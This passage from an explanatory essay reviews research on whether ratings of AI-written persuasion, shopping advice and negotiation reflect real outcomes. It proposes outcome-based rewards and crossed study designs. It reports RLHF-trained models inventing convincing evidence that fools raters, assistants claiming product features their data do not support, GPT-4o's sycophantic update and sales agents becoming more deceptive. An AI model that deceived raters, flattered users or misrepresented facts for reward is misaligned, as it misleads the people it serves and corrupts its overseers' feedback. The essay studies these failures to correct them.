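|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
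| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points for the general reward model. Evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

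Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on its programs after training than before (558 seconds against 540). The increase didn't come from a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained.

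Training changed what the models wrote more than how friendly or confident it sounded. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. One argument included made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained coding model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found its programs harder to read and relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raters miss well-hidden errors than that they like a certain tone.

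Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on actual correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. In the question-answering task, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Someone who compared the models by approval would have preferred those from the main experiment, whose correctness had barely improved.

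### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that major bugs may explain much of the original result. They found that the original code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the trained model could rarely work out the right answer. During training, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so without the passage they had no way to check the answer.

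Chandna and colleagues first reran the training with the general reward model in roughly its original form. Reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. About 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

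Missing text explains only part of the result. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as reward rose. The choice of model or the instruction to reason first must also have mattered, but they didn't test those two changes separately. They also didn't rerun the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't test how much this affected the result.

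The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how far this experiment shows models acting on it. The results from human evaluators are still informative, because the evaluators did have the passage and yet approved far more wrong answers after training. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human evaluators also lack time to check a long text.

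When the reward model isn't given the passage, success has almost no weight in the reward. In the best-of-16 calculation, setting that weight to zero moves the turning point from −0.75 to 0, so even a mild conflict between tone and success lowers success. Omitting the passage was probably a mistake in a reading test, since the developer could easily have supplied it. In persuasion and negotiation, the reward model normally lacks the information it needs to judge success. It can score a letter about a deposit, but it has no information about whether the landlord paid.

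### What a shopping assistant claims

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Machine Bullshit*, using a task where the model did have the relevant information. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that disregards whether it is true. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. An AI assistant has a table of the products' features and advises the customer.

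The researchers looked at what the assistant claimed about the cheapest product. In a third of 3,600 scenarios, the table showed that the product had the feature. In another third it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest the entry was blank. The results below are for a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
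|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, its table supported the claim 73% of the time (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8). After training, the table supported the claim 39% of the time. The table listed the feature in a third of all scenarios, so a customer learned very little from the trained assistant's claims.

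Customers' ratings did not reveal this. More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top satisfaction score, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. These estimated beliefs stayed much more accurate than its statements to customers, so training seems to have mainly weakened the link between its beliefs and its statements.

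A language model judge also labelled four kinds of misleading language, and the researchers estimated how much each kind reduced the value customers got from their purchases. All four became more common in the shop after training, but the estimated reductions differed.

| Kind of language | Cost to the customer before RLHF | Cost after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| True statements chosen to mislead | 0.49 | 0.89 |
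| Claims without evidence | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Vague qualifiers | 0.15 | None detected |
| Flowery language without substance | None detected | None detected |

Flowery language is the closest of the four to tone. It became about 40 percentage points more common, but there is no sign that it harmed anyone. Customers lost out when the assistant misrepresented a product, whether through selective truths or claims without evidence. Training the assistant to sound plainer would remove the flowery language but not the misrepresentation.

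People often disagreed about how to label these categories, and the judge matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases. The claims about product features are easier to classify, so the 73% and 39% figures are more reliable than the costs.

Training probably causes false claims less often than the shop scenario suggests. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to hear that it had the feature they wanted. The four kinds of misleading language became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common on their general set of 2,400 scenarios, which covered 100 kinds of AI assistant. Both models they trained were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

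### Agents trained on a judge's scores

In those experiments, training left success unchanged or made the model's claims less accurate. The calculation suggests that, more often, the model does improve, but the ratings exaggerate how much. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *SOTOPIA-π*. They trained an AI agent to reach private goals in role-played conversations, such as persuading a reluctant friend to join a trip or agreeing on a price. GPT-4 scored how fully the agent had reached its goal, from 0 to 10.

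The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, first on conversations between GPT-4 agents and then on its own conversations, keeping only the ones that GPT-4 scored highly. GPT-4 and human evaluators then scored the agents on 14 difficult tasks.

| Agent | Score from GPT-4 | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |
| Trained Mistral | 5.71 | 4.29 |

GPT-4 rated the trained agent only 0.18 points below its own agent, while people rated it 0.96 points below. A general tendency to give high scores, or to favour text that resembles its own, can't explain this, because GPT-4 overrated its own agent by less than half as much as it overrated the trained agent. The gap between GPT-4's scores and people's also grew during training. The agent had evidently learned something that GPT-4 rewarded and people didn't, but the scores don't show what it was.

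People still agreed that the trained agent was better at reaching its goals than the original Mistral. They also scored it 1.91 points higher for its relationships with other characters, but only 0.09 higher for financial and material benefits. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with money, so these scores don't establish that the agent was pleasant but bad at bargaining. But a developer who wanted a better negotiator would have to measure the prices it negotiates separately.

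The human evaluators may have overrated the agent too, because their scores are also ratings. They read a conversation between two AI characters and judged whether one had reached its goal.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

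OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

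A small increase in the share of user feedback in the training signal can be enough to make training encourage sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal gives usefulness a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of −0.3, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, sycophancy has a combined weight of −0.08. At 30%, its weight is +0.03, so training now encourages it. The weight on usefulness only falls from 0.86 to 0.79, so the model would still become more useful, and tests of usefulness would look fine.

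Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, generally gave good results.
- A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.
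- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

The A/B test couldn't have provided an independent check. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the thumbs ratings were also the new reward signal. If users reward agreement, a model trained to agree with them will do well on such a test. OpenAI followed these results despite its testers' unease.

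The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to adjust its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later account, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

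This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report what happened when it removed the thumbs-up signal alone. It also didn't report how much more often the model agreed with users, or whether its answers became less accurate. The thumbs-up signal came from users judging replies to their own messages, whereas Wen and colleagues studied paid evaluators with no stake in the answer. Users may have more reason to reward agreement, so replacing them with third-party raters might have reduced this problem.

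## Training on outcomes instead of ratings

A developer who doesn't trust ratings can train a model on outcomes instead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, correctness rose even though approval hardly changed. Persuasion and negotiation have no correct answers to check against, but a developer can measure how a message affected its recipients, calculate what a deal was worth, or wait to ask for ratings until people have seen the consequences. All three methods rely less on raters' guesses about whether a text will work. The first two also expose a conflict of interest, because a text that succeeds for its sender may harm its recipient.

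### Rewarding a measured outcome

Training requires scoring thousands of new texts, far more than anyone could test on real recipients. So developers measure the outcomes of texts that people have already read, train a reward model to predict those outcomes, and use its predictions to score new texts. This works like RLHF, except that the reward model is trained on what recipients did or came to believe instead of what raters liked.

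In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind. As in the experiments with debaters, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with an AI. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the best-of-N procedure from the previous section, with predicted persuasion as the reward.

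The researchers compared this method with imitation, in which they trained a model to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows the effects on two open Llama models.

| Method | Attitude change, points | Share of claims that were accurate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

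The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

The researchers attribute much of AI's persuasiveness to the number of factual claims it makes, but claim count explains only a little of the reward model's effect. Choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. Across different instructions to the models, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.32-point effect. The reward model probably also selected for better arguments or more effective wording,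 but the study doesn't establish which.

The reward was also based only on attitude change at the end of the conversation. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, but a reward model trained on immediate change can't favour arguments with lasting effects. Attitude change is also an uncertain proxy for action, as the petition experiments showed.

Meta trained its advertising model on something people did. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Facebook advertisers had often run several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as preferred. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the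 pairs, then trained a small Llama 2 model to maximise:

predicted performance − β × drift from the original model − α × length

The model's developers added a length penalty because training otherwise made the ads too long. Replacing ratings with clicks therefore didn't stop the model from drifting towards a style they didn't want.

In the ten-week field test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate curated examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain could be trivial or substantial. If 1% of viewers would otherwise have clicked, a 6.7% improvement means about one extra click per 1,500 views.

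This is good evidence that training on recipients' behaviour can work outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that clicks are a better reward than ratings, because no advertiser received a model trained on ratings. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a stable signal. An ad that arouses curiosity and then disappoints could get many clicks without selling anything.

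### Calculating what a deal is worth

A negotiation ends in terms that a developer can score with a formula. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, proposed one for buyers, and tested it on newer models in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026):

utility = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × bargaining power + 1.10 × match

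- Surplus is (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost), the share of the available gain that the buyer keeps.
- Bargaining power is (asking price − price) / (asking price − seller's cost), which measures how far the buyer moved the seller.
- Match is the similarity between the item bought and the item wanted, with 1 for the same item.

A failed negotiation scores 0. Suppose a buyer has a budget of $500 for a camera that costs the seller $400, and the seller asks for $550. At a price of $450, surplus is 0.5, bargaining power is 0.67 and match is 1, which gives a utility of 2.20.

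Oh and colleagues fitted the three weights to human choices using the Bradley–Terry model. They recruited online workers to read pairs of negotiations, with the final price and product shown, and choose the one more favourable to the buyer. The 2026 paper reports 180 recruits, some of whom were excluded for failing attention checks, while the 2025 paper reports 20 participants but exactly the same weights. The formula scored 0.80 at predicting people's choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

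Ratings therefore still matter here, but they can do less harm. The formula has no term for warmth or confidence, so a buyer can't raise its score by sounding pleasant unless that gets a better deal. The raters also knew the price, which a person comparing two draft offers would not know.

With these weights, however, an agent that maximised the utility would sometimes accept a worthless deal to avoid having none. A buyer who pays $500, the most the camera is worth to them, gains nothing but scores 1.40. A buyer who gets the camera for $450 in 60% of negotiations, and otherwise walks away, gains $30 on average but scores only 1.32.

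The main experiments put the formula in the buyer's instructions instead of using it as a training reward. The buyer had to estimate the seller's cost, calculate the utility of possible prices and bargain for the price with the highest utility. The table compares these instructions with a general instruction to reason before acting and with offers that rise on a fixed schedule from half the budget to the full budget. The seller was DeepSeek-v3.2, and failed negotiations counted as zero profit.

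| Buyer and method | Deals | Profit per attempt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, general reasoning | 99.6% | $22.50 | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.1, fixed schedule | 50.4% | $25.10 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.1, utility formula | 99.1% | $30.70 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general reasoning | 99.8% | $6.10 | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed schedule | 67.1% | $40.60 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, utility formula | 99.8% | $19.60 | 1.78 |

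Both buyers made more profit with the formula than with general reasoning. But Sonnet earned about twice as much by following the fixed schedule, even though it lost a third of its deals. GPT-5.1 made more money with the fixed schedule than with general reasoning but got a much lower utility, which shows the drawback of the weights.

The gains may also come less from the formula than from the thinking it prompts. In the 2025 experiments, the formula raised GPT-4o's utility from 1.12 to 1.61 when it bargained over a single product. An instruction to consider the seller's costs, flexibility and likely reaction, without any formula, raised it to 1.64.

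In a separate test, Oh and colleagues trained a small open model to imitate the negotiations that people had preferred. The model's utility rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when several products were available, and its deal rate rose from 65% to 93%. With only one product, its utility hardly changed. A model can evidently learn useful bargaining from human preferences when the people judging know how the negotiation ended.

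### Asking for ratings after the consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome first. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A customer asks an AI assistant about three products whose features only the assistant can see.
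2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
4. The rater compares two such experiences, including their outcomes, and chooses the better one.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred experience.

Language models played the customers and raters during training. The assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, because the simulated television's resolution is the same whatever the assistant says.

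The researchers then tested the resulting assistants on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after partial hindsight, in which the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, found out whether their own purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item.

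| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with a lower score if the customer overpaid. On average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing, yet their first ratings were as high as the other group's. Those ratings had no significant correlation with the value of their purchases. A company that collected feedback at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

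This is the clearest evidence that the timing of a rating can matter more than who gives it. The same participants rated the first assistant more than a point lower once they knew what they had bought. However, the shop was designed to produce regret, with hidden features, fixed requirements and replies written in advance, and both assistants used a small Llama 3 model. Training on hindsight helped less outside the shop. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

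Hindsight simulation would also be harder to apply to persuasion. Whether a landlord returns a deposit may depend on the letter he receives, whereas a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant says about it. The simulator would have to predict the landlord's response from the letter, so it could mistake a confident but ineffective letter for an effective one, just as a rater does. A developer could avoid this by waiting for real landlords to reply, but training would be much slower.

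### When the sender's success harms the recipient

The assistant in the shop was supposed to serve the person giving the rating, but a persuader or negotiator serves someone else. Rewarding the sender's success does not penalize misleading the recipient. The persuasion reward model increased attitude change and reduced accuracy, and Oh and colleagues' formula has no term for the seller's interests. They warn that most of their simulated markets allow lying, so training agents to do well in them could encourage deception.

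*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind. El and Zou had two small models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most readers chose and, in a second version, also on the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' new messages for deception and other harms. The results below are for the second version.

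| Task and model | How often readers chose the trained model over the original | Deceptive messages before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

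The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The 14.0% rise, in the first row above, is an increase from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The rise for Qwen's social media posts is much larger, from about 17 to 49, but Llama's posts became less deceptive.

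These "sales" and "votes" were also simulated readers' preferences between two messages. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the participants said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that training made the descriptions more appealing, but nobody bought anything. The experiment is therefore at least as much a warning about recipients' preferences as about sales targets, because the readers who chose the more deceptive messages were the ones those messages would have misled.

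The persuasion experiments are better evidence for the objection because they measured real people's attitudes. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 on average. They also made roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average (29.7% of 22.1 factual claims, compared with 16.0% of 5.6). The people who wanted opinion changed got a better result while the people they persuaded were left worse informed.

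### Combining rewards

Recipients' ratings could limit this harm, because recipients have reason to object when someone misleads or pressures them. In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, the agent that tricked its counterparts into listing their offers got some of the worst ratings. A preference for courteous treatment may therefore be useful, even if it sometimes costs the sender money.

Recipients can penalise only the harm they notice, though, and they showed little sign of noticing false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers. The shop's customers lowered their ratings only after learning what they had bought. A later rating should therefore be a better restraint than an immediate one.

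A developer could subtract the losses that recipients report from the sender's gain:

reward = sender's gain − λ × recipients' reported losses

Suppose a shop makes $20 per sale. An honest pitch sells to 50 of 100 customers and earns $1,000. A misleading one sells to 60 and earns $1,200, but it costs customers $1,000 in unsuitable purchases. The reward is the shop's earnings minus λ times the losses customers report. If customers have noticed only a tenth of their losses when they give feedback, they report $100, and the honest pitch gets the higher reward only if λ is above 2. If the shop waits for feedback until customers have used the product, and they report $800, any λ above 0.25 is enough.

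A negotiating agent that gave heavy weight to the recipient's interests would defeat its own purpose. In the laptop example, the two sides' gains add up to $200 whatever price they agree on, so an agent that weighted both equally would have no reason to bargain. Rewarding the seller's satisfaction creates a similar problem, because he may resent a low price even if the buyer obtained it honestly. It would be better to ask him later whether the buyer misled or threatened him than whether he liked the deal.

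None of these studies trained a model on both the sender's success and the recipient's interests, so it is unclear how well a combined reward would work.

### Requiring truthful messages

A truthfulness constraint removes the need to choose λ, because it rules out false claims no matter how effective they are. But explicitly instructing a model to be truthful doesn't seem to be enough, since El and Zou report that harmful behaviour emerged even when they did this.

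Checking the claims is more promising, since some evidence suggests that false ones add little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts and evidence (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which was not significant). This test is fairly weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all their experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making many claims rapidly.

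If false claims don't make replies more persuasive, removing them should reduce persuasiveness only slightly. Suppose a model writes 12 replies, a fact-checker rejects three, and the reward model chooses from the other nine. If predicted persuasiveness follows a bell curve and is unrelated to accuracy, the best of nine replies is 1.49 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12. The developer would keep about 91% of the persuasiveness gained by choosing the best reply. The loss would be larger if the rejected replies tended to be the most persuasive.

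The fact-checker would also have to be reliable. The automated checker in the persuasion study correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers, which is good enough for comparing averages. But training that selects passing replies thousands of times would tend to favour the errors the checker misses.

Even a perfect fact-checker would let through true statements that mislead. In the shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, such statements harmed customers more after training than unsupported claims did. A letter to a landlord could accurately say that courts sometimes award tenants three times the deposit but omit that this never happens in cases like his. The letter would pass the check, and he might pay more than he owed. If he later learned how courts treat such cases, his complaint would point to an omission that neither his payment nor the fact-checker had revealed.

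## Designing an evaluation that separates tone from success

Developers can't measure the outcome of every text, so they need to know when they can safely use ratings instead. To find out, researchers have to collect both ratings and outcomes for the same texts and vary tone separately from content, which few papers on AI persuasion do.

### How two recent papers used raters

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Bayesian persuasion, a technique from economics. The AI persuader tells the recipient how often it would recommend something bad, and the recipient uses that figure to decide how far to trust a recommendation. Some messages spelled out the calculation, and others put the same reasoning in everyday language. For the human evaluation, 25 AI researchers, nearly all of them graduate students, compared these messages with messages from two ordinary methods.

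He and colleagues report that the researchers preferred the new method 63% of the time. That figure covers 625 judgments, but in 125 of them both messages came from the new method, so it won whatever the rater chose. In the other 500 it won 273 times, or 54.6%. The result also varied by question.

| Question | Preferred the new method |
|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 69% |
| Persuasiveness | 61% |
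| Credibility | 60% |
| Emotional resonance | 42% |
| Fluency | 41% |

Each percentage comes from 100 judgments of only 20 pairs of messages. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for persuasiveness would run from 51% to 70%. But people who read the same pair react to the same quirks. With five judgments per pair and a correlation of 0.25 between them, the 100 judgments would give about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval would run from 47% to 73%.

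Style may also have influenced the raters' answers. Their comments suggested that a visible calculation made a message seem authoritative even when they hadn't fully checked the calculation.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *MA²P*, tested a planning procedure for AI persuaders. Two master's students in computer science compared 400 pairs of conversations, one with the procedure and one without. Each student apparently judged a separate set of 200, one for DeepSeek-v3 and the other for GPT-4o-mini, so the human evidence on each model is one person's judgment, and nobody can check whether the two students would have agreed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that time and budget limited the number of raters.

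The students agreed moderately with an LLM judge (0.549, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also played the recipient in every conversation and decided whether the persuasion had succeeded. The agreement suggests that the judge's ratings partly reflect the students' preferences, but it doesn't show that the procedure persuades people.

Ratings like these can show that a particular group of readers finds one set of messages more logical or convincing. They can also expose an incoherent argument before anyone sends it. He and colleagues defined persuasiveness for their raters as a text's actual ability to change intentions, attitudes or behaviour, but none of the raters was a recipient, so they could only guess at that ability.

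Other researchers have compared preference with performance. In *RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had programmers solve coding tasks with help from different language models. Signs of preference, such as how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions, did not correlate with the programmers' performance. The same programmers supplied both the preferences and the results, but the study is old and covered only a handful of models, and accepting a suggestion isn't quite the same as rating it. Noels and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Matz and colleagues, who had ChatGPT tailor messages to readers' psychological profiles. Tailoring sometimes increased how much people were willing to pay or donate, but it had a larger and more consistent effect on how persuasive they found the messages.

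### A crossed design for fundraising appeals

Suppose a charity wants to know whether it can use ratings to choose its appeals. It could write each appeal in four versions, combining two tones (warm and plain) with two levels of substance (strong and weak). The strong versions include a sentence telling readers that a sponsor will double their gift, which the weak versions replace with a fact about the charity's history. The warm versions greet and thank the reader and sound friendly throughout, while the plain versions make the same request without these touches.

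The study has five steps:

1. The charity writes 20 different appeals in all four versions, making 80 messages of similar length. With only one appeal, a single clumsy phrase could decide the result.
2. Separate groups of readers check that the warm and plain versions differ in tone but not in content.
3. The charity randomly assigns each person on its mailing list to one message and records whether they donate within a month, and how much. The sponsor really does double the gifts of people who receive that offer.
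4. Third-party raters compare two versions of the same appeal, in random order, without knowing how much either raised.
5. The charity's fundraising staff, who are the principals here, make the same comparisons under the same conditions.

The second step matters because a change of tone can easily alter the content. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, one model stopped giving the recipe the user had requested. To catch such changes, one group of readers could answer factual questions about a single version, such as how much the charity asks for and whether anyone will double the gift. Another group could rate its warmth.

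A check with too few readers could miss a real difference in content between two versions. If about 90% of readers answer a question correctly, testing 100 readers per version would measure the difference only to within about 8 percentage points. Getting within 5 points would take about 280 readers per version.

He and colleagues ran part of such a design with simulated recipients. They kept the layout of the calculations but made some of them wrong and made others irrelevant by attaching the numbers to something unrelated to the decision.

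| Calculation in the message | Recipient knew the theory | Recipient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% accepted | 55% accepted |
| Irrelevant | 75% accepted | 47% accepted |
| Wrong | 56% accepted | 26% accepted |

Wrong calculations clearly did worse, so the recipients weren't responding to the layout alone. But irrelevant calculations did almost as well as correct ones, and with 100 scenarios in each cell, the gaps of 5 and 8 points could be due to chance. He and colleagues conclude that the appearance of authority contributed more than correct reasoning. The test doesn't fully separate the two because it had no matching set of correct, irrelevant and wrong messages in a plain style. The recipients were also copies of DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that wrote the messages.

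### Which comparisons test the two claims

The charity's study would test both claims about tone, along with a check that raters respond to substance at all.

| Comparison | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Warm against plain, same substance | The weaker claim holds if raters prefer the warm version and both raise the same amount |
| Warm and weak against plain and strong | The stronger claim holds if raters prefer the warm version and the plain one raises more |
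| Strong against weak, same tone | Raters notice and value the better offer if they prefer the strong version |

Donation data are essential to the first comparison because a preference for warm appeals may be good judgement if those appeals raise more money. In practice, "the same amount" will mean that any difference is too small for the study to detect.

The second comparison works only if the sponsor's offer brings in more money, as the charity guesses it will. If the offer doesn't, the plain and strong version won't have outperformed the warm and weak one, and the study can't test the stronger claim however the raters vote. The charity should therefore choose an offer that has worked before.

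The design can also test for the effect found in the second Dr Fox experiment, in which ratings stopped tracking content when the delivery was seductive. A similar effect here would be a smaller gap in ratings between strong and weak appeals when both are warm than when neither is. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large overall effect of tone or substance.

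### How many people the study needs

By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If raters prefer one text with probability p, the number of comparisons needed to distinguish p from an even split is:

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. For donations, where a and b are the shares of people who give after each message and m is their average, the number of people per message type is:

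[1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

| True effect | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer one text 60% of the time | 194 comparisons |
| Raters prefer one text 55% of the time | 780 comparisons |
| Raters prefer one text 52% of the time | 4,900 comparisons |
| Donors rise from 10% to 15% | 685 people per group |
| Donors rise from 10% to 12% | 3,800 people per group |
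| Donors rise from 10% to 11% | 14,700 people per group |

At three minutes each, 780 comparisons take 39 hours of raters' time. A rise in donors from 10% to 12% would bring in a fifth more donors, which most charities would welcome, but detecting it between any two of the four versions takes about 15,200 recipients in total. Developers use ratings because they are more practical to collect than results from that many recipients.

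The stronger claim, that people prefer one text but the other brings in more donations, requires a larger sample because the study has to detect both effects. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting its effect and the two tests are independent, the study will detect both only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,030 comparisons and 5,000 recipients in each of the two groups.

Negotiation studies can also be too small. In Jeong and colleagues' Craigslist experiment, sellers accepted 12.9% of offers in one tone and 8.7% in the other. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 860 sellers for each tone, but the experiment had 775 in total. A negotiation study can also vary tone and substance independently, for example by making a warm and a blunt offer at each of two prices. It would then score each offer by the buyer's expected gain, so that failed deals count.

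### Using a small outcome sample to check ratings

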